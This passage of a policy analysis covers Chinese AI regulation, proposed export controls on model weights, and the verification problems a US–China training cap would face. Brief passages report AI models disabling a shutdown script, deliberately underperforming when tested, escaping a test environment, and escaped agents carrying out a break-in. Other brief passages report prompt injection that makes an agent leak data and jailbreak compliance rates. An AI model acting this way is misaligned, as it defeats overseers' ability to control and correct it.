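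| NDRC | Plans the economy and reviews foreign investment |
| Commerce and science ministries | Control exports of technology |
| TC260 | Writes technical standards |

Several of these bodies responded when OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly through China in early 2026. MIIT issued a warning through its database on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely.

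In this case the overlap did little harm, because the agencies gave similar advice and each reached a different audience. It could cause more trouble if one agency wanted a lab to publish its model weights and another wanted to keep them in China. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety where some of the agencies can settle such questions. The group's vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, so he helps write standards that would apply to his lab.

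### The 2026 framework and the draft laws

TC260 published the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, with guidance from the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Unlike the 31 filing risks, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers dangers that appear when a model acts on its own. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI may be starting to speed up its own improvement, and that people may be unable to predict or control the pace.

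The second version, in 2025, warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the only remedy it proposed was for developers to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. The third version compares open and closed models more evenly. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, while users can strip the safeguards from an open model and its developer can't repair every copy.

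Regulators have practical reasons not to ban open weights. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. The Standard reported that restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

The framework is guidance, so regulators can't punish a lab for ignoring it. For agents, though, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. A mandatory standard suits a market with many labs because it sets a minimum for all of them, so a careful lab no longer has to worry that a competitor will save money by doing less.

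China still has no general AI law. Two groups of legal scholars, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, have written drafts. In early 2026 both groups gave more attention to extreme risks. The Academy's group proposed requiring developers of large general models to monitor and assess the risk of losing control of them, and extending the same duty to agents. Concordia AI considers it unclear whether or when the government will pass a law.

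Two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have suggested a permanent centre to assess open-source models and sort them by capability and how widely they could spread. This would directly address the problem of the least careful lab, because the centre would assess every strong open model before or soon after release, whoever made it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* also says that Beijing may grade open models by risk.

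### Export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of exports that it bans or restricts. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

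- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The condition on training compute would not affect any developer yet, because the largest Chinese runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb for pre-training compute, a model the size of Kimi K3 would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, almost five times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for its largest V4 model. The size condition matters more, because ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek's and Meituan's largest models have 1.6 trillion, and either company could stay below the threshold by choosing a slightly smaller design.

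The ranking condition is the hardest to avoid and to interpret. The draft doesn't name a ranking, and rankings often disagree. Since most of the top models on OpenRouter are now Chinese, a usage ranking could cover small, cheap models that are no more dangerous than many others.

The controls would close less of the filing system's gap than their size suggests, as this comparison shows:

| Activity | Needs CAC filing? | Needs an export licence under the proposal? |
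| --- | --- | --- |
| Public chatbot in China | Yes | No |
| Model used only inside a Chinese lab | No | No |
| Foreigners using a model through an app or online interface | No | No |
| Giving a foreign company the weights | No | Yes, if the model meets a condition |
| Publishing new weights for anyone to download | No, unless the lab also offers a public service | Yes, but through automatic licensing |

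Officials want the automatic licences to take effect almost as soon as a company reports the export. Officials would also exempt anything already public, which gives labs a reason to release large models before the rule is final. The proposal would ban the export of some AI tools for generating malicious code, and the ministry cited attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk thinks the limits on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property.

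One part, which took effect at once, requires companies to register planned exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so within a week, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cited a state media account. Their quick response supports the view that the Party can command the labs. But registration required little of them, so it doesn't show whether a lab would obey as quickly if officials told it to delay its flagship model for six months.

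Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills became public eight days after the proposal. The company had filtered the model's training data, so it must have started the work before the proposal was announced. Officials' warnings over the summer may have influenced the decision, and so may concern about foreign customers. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, still described both the list of technologies and the registration duty as unsettled.

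### Regulating cloud providers instead

Regulators could try to avoid overseeing many labs by regulating the few companies that rent out large amounts of compute. A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how many chips they use. A customer running about 1,300 H100s at full speed for 90 days could carry out 10^25 operations, and its provider would almost certainly notice a job that size. The provider could report such customers and refuse to serve any that hadn't passed a safety review.

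Concordia AI reported that the AI Industry Alliance already treats cloud providers as the main point of control for agents. During the OpenClaw episode, the alliance collected good practices and ran security tests on the providers' platforms. This makes sense because many users run agents on rented servers, where the provider can correct unsafe settings for thousands of customers at once.

The approach fits the training of frontier models much less well, because most of the seven leading developers don't simply rent chips from a Chinese company:

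| Developer | Source of training compute | Effect of a rule on Chinese cloud providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Largely their own data centres, with some overseas capacity | They would report on themselves |
| DeepSeek | Its own chips in China | Little or none |
| Moonshot | Several providers, preferably overseas | Misses the overseas part |
| MiniMax | Buys compute from Alibaba Cloud; other sources not public | Covers at least part |
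| Zhipu | Nvidia and Huawei chips; split between owned and rented not public | Covers an unknown part |

Moonshot's case shows how much such a rule could miss. Kimi K3 was almost certainly trained on Nvidia Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A lab that buys smuggled chips is unlikely to appear in any provider's reports, and Chinese officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Thailand.

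The rule would also create conflicts of interest. Alibaba would have to police MiniMax, a company it owns shares in and whose models compete with its own Qwen models. It could overlook a breach to protect its investment or use a safety report to delay a rival's release. A government inspector would have to check the reports, which would bring back some of the work the rule was meant to save.

A customer could also split its work among several providers so that none sees the whole job. This is hard for pre-training but easy for much of post-training, so regulators would have to combine the providers' records. They could start with the national computing network's database, but it tracks where chips are, not which models they train.

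American limits on renting chips could make oversight through cloud providers more useful. If Moonshot and others have to bring their training back to China in 2027, some of it will move to Alibaba, Tencent and the state telecoms companies, where Chinese officials can see it. Regulators would still have to inspect DeepSeek and the cloud companies' own labs directly. These are at least four of the seven labs, so a rule for cloud providers could support inspections but couldn't replace them.

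## What several Chinese labs mean for a US–China agreement

Chinese regulators can inspect a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou but American officials can't, so an agreement between the two governments to limit frontier AI would need some way for each side to check the other's compliance. The number of Chinese labs affects how hard that would be, though less than you might expect from counting them.

### What an agreement would have to settle

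Companies train nearly all frontier models, so a US–China agreement would have to define which companies each government answers for. A list of names would soon go out of date, because companies from other industries, such as Meituan and Xiaomi, have started training large models. A rule covering any developer with more than a set number of chips would last longer.

The two sides would also have to choose what to limit. Many proposals cap the compute in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty of this kind. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 used, and monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e). Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large run, would need about five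 years to reach 10^24 operations. Such a low monitoring threshold leaves little room to split a forbidden run among small clusters.

A US–China agreement would need ways to detect breaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what a country does with thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers think the six could eventually give governments confidence in each other's compliance, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment. The built-in features would probably work worst in China, which uses smuggled Nvidia chips that are on no official list and Huawei chips that American officials would be reluctant to trust.

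Finally, the two countries must settle how quickly each needs to detect a breach by the other, which depends on how far a cheater could get before being caught.

### One campus or seven labs

Suppose an agreement capped each training run at 10^25 operations, about half the size of the largest Chinese runs so far. The cap could apply to a China where one national lab trains every large model on a single campus, or to one where seven labs train separately, in their own data centres and on chips rented from several clouds at home and abroad.

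A single campus would be easier to monitor than seven separate labs. If it held all 128,000 H100-equivalent chips that ChinaTalk estimated for Chinese training, it would draw about 0.23 gigawatts at the efficiency of the Ulanqab site. Inspectors could count the chips in one place and learn one set of software. With seven labs, they would need to enter many buildings and compare records from several cloud providers to see whether a lab had split up a large training run.

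But inspectors would also have to rule out a second, secret campus. Training uses less than 5% of the chips in ChinaTalk's national total, so a government that wanted to cheat could take chips from other work. China's national computing network monitors 1,129 facilities, and most of them probably have more than 16 H100e. Inspectors would have to check those sites whether China had one lab or seven, so the number of sites matters more to them than the number of labs.

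Seven labs would also leave more traces outside China than one pooled effort. When a Chinese lab rents chips in Malaysia, the foreign company that owns them now needs an American licence for large rentals. Washington could require usage records as a condition of that licence, but it could not impose the same condition on a data centre in Inner Mongolia. However, the licensing rule is also pushing training back into China, where American officials can see less of it.

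### The chance of a breach

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of breaking the cap in a given year, whatever the others do. With one national lab, the chance of a breach is 5%. With seven labs, the chance of at least one breach is about 30% (1 − 0.95^7). Beijing would face a similar problem, because five American labs with the same risk would give about a 23% chance of at least one breach.

The 30% is probably too high, because Chinese labs answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 4% chance that Beijing decides to cheat and all seven labs join in. Otherwise, each lab has a 1.04% chance of cheating on its own. Each lab's total risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one breach is 0.04 + 0.96 × (1 − 0.9896^7), or about 11%. If every breach depended on an order from Beijing, seven labs would be no riskier than one.

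The 5% chance of cheating might also be different for a single national lab. A private lab might cheat to impress investors or compete with a nearby rival, while a national lab might cheat for military reasons. Nobody has measured either probability, but one national lab with a 30% chance of cheating would be about as likely to break the cap as seven independent labs with a 5% chance each.

With several competing labs, local officials could make an agreement harder to enforce. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their factories, and Beijing had to send inspection teams. Officials in a city that depends on a famous AI lab for jobs and prestige would have the same motive to overlook violations.

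A breach by a company is easier to repair than one by a government. Beijing could punish a lab that broke the cap and preserve the agreement, but if a national lab broke it, Washington would assume that China's leaders had approved. The Carnegie Endowment discusses "chips for safety", in which the United States eases its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. With separate labs, Washington could respond to a breach of such a deal by blocking chip sales to one lab while still allowing them to the others. However, Beijing could quietly encourage a company to cheat and then blame it.

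### How far a cheater could get

A lab with few chips would need a long time to gain much by cheating. The table assumes that training chips work at 40% of their top speed and that inspectors find any secret training run within 90 days. It divides ChinaTalk's 128,000 H100e among the labs in the same illustrative shares as earlier. The last column converts extra compute into time at the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling.

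| Developer | Training chips (H100e) | Days needed for a run ten times the cap | Largest run in 90 days | Gain over a lab at the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National lab | 128,000 | 23 | 40 times the cap | 17 months |
| Largest of seven unequal labs | 45,000 | 64 | 14 times | 12 months |
| One of seven equal labs | 18,300 | 158 | 5.7 times | 8 months |
| Smallest of seven unequal labs | 6,400 | 452 | 2 times | 3 months |

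The best American models are about seven months ahead, so a Chinese lab would have to use about 4.5 times the compute the cap allows to catch up. The largest lab and the national lab could do that before inspectors found out, but the smallest couldn't. The national lab would need less than two weeks. These gains are rough estimates because the table applies the institute's rate, which describes a lab's total compute, to a single run.

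Multiplying each risk by its gain gives a way to compare one national lab with several competing labs. A national lab with a 5% risk and a 17-month gain scores about 0.9 months. Seven equal labs acting independently, with a 30% risk and an 8-month gain, score about 2.5. If Beijing accounts for four-fifths of their risk, as in the 11% example, they also score about 0.9. So the comparison depends mainly on how much of the risk comes from Beijing, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

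This measure covers only the lead gained from a breach. A small lab could still do harm if it breached the agreement, produced a dangerous model and published the weights.

### Keeping a breach secret

A large secret training run needs many people. If 200 employees know about it and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If Beijing organised the same breach at seven labs, 1,400 people would know and a leak would be almost certain.

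That advantage disappears when one lab cheats on its own, because no more people would know about it than at a national lab. But competitors could help detect the cheating. Researchers often move between the Beijing labs and take their knowledge with them, and a lab that kept to the cap would have a strong reason to expose a competitor that exceeded it. Several labs also publish their models' parameter and training token counts, which lets outsiders estimate the compute used. A lab with a secret run would have to stop publishing those figures or invent them.

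Competitors and employees would need to expose nearly all breaches to offset the added risk from having more labs, though. If a national lab has a 5% chance of cheating each year and a 63% chance of being exposed if it does, the chance of an undiscovered breach is about 1.9% a year. Seven independent labs, each with the same 5% risk, would match that only if about 95% of breaches were exposed.

Reports have already emerged that DeepSeek trained on smuggled Blackwell chips and that Moonshot used Blackwells for Kimi K3, although both companies had strong reasons to hide this. But a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a training run might be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe would work only if Beijing promised to protect the people who used them and kept that promise.

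### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have not yet agreed to any limits on AI training. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks in technical detail, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

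A two-year freeze ended when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* listed AI among the major issues that got only a light touch. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that details were still scant as the next summit approached and that past efforts had turned into airings of grievances.

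The dialogue finally began in September. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

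Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, produced a joint commitment to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the Chinese and American versions of the text. They are nearly identical, but the American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

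Neither president had promised to slow AI development. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit Trump wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said China took the same position. Xi was more cautious and said AI must always remain under human control.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

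The number of labs matters for such a channel. If one of Moonshot's models escaped a test, Washington would hear about it only if Moonshot told a Chinese agency and that agency decided to pass the news on. News from a national lab would probably reach the leadership faster, but the government might be less willing to report its own lab's accident than a private company's.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department published its limits on renting chips abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account,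 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for lasting human control.

The Shenzhen understanding would be harder to verify than a cap on training. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, but outsiders would see little evidence of how much a commander relies on a machine's advice. The two governments haven't explained how they would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The number of Chinese labs hardly matters for this agreement, because the armed forces decide how to use a model, whoever made it.

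The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site udn, and Trump and Xi are due to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In a commentary for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would suit a country with many developers, since one minimum standard could apply to all of them.

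Some Americans expect little from negotiations with China. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and wants a narrow dialogue combined with the strongest possible pressure through export controls. If that is right, the 4% chance in the breach example that Beijing itself decides to cheat is far too low, and the number of labs matters even less.

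### No single counterpart on either side

Both governments would struggle to carry out an agreement, because the officials who understand frontier models usually aren't the ones who can give orders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

Most of the American expertise is at CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models. CAISI can't block a release, and labs work with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Two months later officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. A June executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and encouraged developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

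Other agencies do parts of the job. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The National Security Agency has far more influence than CAISI, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. Bessent leads the dialogue because he leads the trade talks, but his staff is small and his department has seldom dealt with AI.

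China has the same problem. The foreign ministry, the armed forces and the agencies that oversee AI at home all have a stake. Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, outranks most of them but is an economic official.

Merging the labs would not fill this gap, because China would still lack a government body with the skill and authority to judge whether a frontier model is too dangerous. A merger might even hide the problem. A national lab would have both expertise and authority, and its director could speak for Chinese AI in Geneva or Miami, but would be reporting on the lab's own conduct. Civil nuclear power is a better model. The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit some Chinese sites under a voluntary agreement, while several companies operate the reactors.

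The Geneva talks suggest that negotiating without such bodies is risky, although accounts of the talks differ. The Carnegie Endowment blames mismatched delegations and says the Americans brought technical experts. Asia Society says the channel ended when the administration changed because diplomats and White House staff ran the American side too. It expects a looser arrangement to emerge over one or two years, with technical exchanges on narrow risks under political supervision. Biological weapons may be an easier first topic than hacking, because neither government wants third parties to get them, while each suspects the other of cyberattacks.

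### The pacing dispute

Without an agreement, American labs could still slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports some slowing but thinks China limits how much is safe. Qian quotes the central claim of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: if American companies slow by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

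1. American labs lead the best Chinese lab by a certain number of months.
2. Chinese labs would continue at full speed while the Americans slowed.
3. A slowdown that cost more months than the lead would put a Chinese lab in front.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the slowdown was meant to reduce.

Amodei concludes that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. It defends the fourth step by pointing to AI's use in censorship and repression. It also warns about careless Chinese labs. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic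 competes with these labs, so it also has a commercial interest in limiting them.

By the first three steps, American labs with a seven-month lead could pause completely for seven months, or work at half speed for 14. The second step probably makes that limit too strict. Distillation is part of the reason Chinese labs are so close, and the Institute for Progress would expect a gap of about 13 months without it. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would run out of better models to copy as they caught up, and would have to close the remaining gap with their own compute. On that rough estimate, they would need closer to 13 months than seven to overtake American labs.

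Qian's objection is that nobody treats the lead as a number. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would let the United States feel comfortable with pacing, but none could say how far ahead would be far enough. Tests consistently put Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still believe China is catching up because of its advantages in other areas. Qian goes through six of them and finds that most matter little to a slowdown:

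- **Talent.** Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange the data they hold.

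The other three concern sales, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI, because no lead will ever feel large enough.

Anthropic partly answers Qian's worry by naming a figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months. But it presents that lead as a target and doesn't promise to slow down on reaching it, so the worry remains. A government could also reasonably want some margin, because benchmarks don't cover models that Chinese labs haven't released.

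China's division into several labs supports Qian's view of how much time there is. American labs' lead over the fastest Chinese lab limits how long they can pause, and that lab has only a fraction of China's chips. Merging five equal labs could bring China's best model forward by roughly three to seven months, so the division gives American labs more room to slow down. The phrase "CCP-associated projects" also makes separate companies with different owners sound like one programme.

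The division among Chinese labs supports Amodei's doubt that Chinese restraint would be reliable. If Beijing promised a matching slowdown, seven labs would have to keep the promise, and the one that broke it would gain most. The extra room that division gives the United States to slow down could also shrink. A long American pause might convince Beijing that a merged lab could take the lead, and tighter chip controls would give it another reason to merge the labs. On balance, the division makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone but harder to organise a joint slowdown.

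### Chinese responses to "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An effort without China would leave out the only country besides the US with several labs near the frontier.

AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, covered the letter on 23 September, in the same issue as TC260's new safety framework. The letter and the framework both express concern about AI that speeds up its own improvement. Before the letter, a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai had discussed AI that improves itself. Its participants included the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

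Official statements have been more about control than speed. Xi's remarks in Washington and Shenzhen commit China to keeping AI under human control, which a lab could claim to do while training as fast as its chips allowed. Trump said that China also wants to leave AI where it is, but this is evidence only of how he understood Beijing. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Amodei's version of pacing lends some support to that suspicion, because it combines a slowdown at American labs with tighter limits on Chinese ones.

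Chinese labs would judge a cap on training compute mostly by where it was set. A limit of 10^26 operations would not yet constrain any of them, so they could keep growing while any American lab at the limit had to stop. A limit of 10^25 would force the largest Chinese developers to make their next models smaller, and start-ups that depend on investors hoping for a bigger model would have the most to lose.
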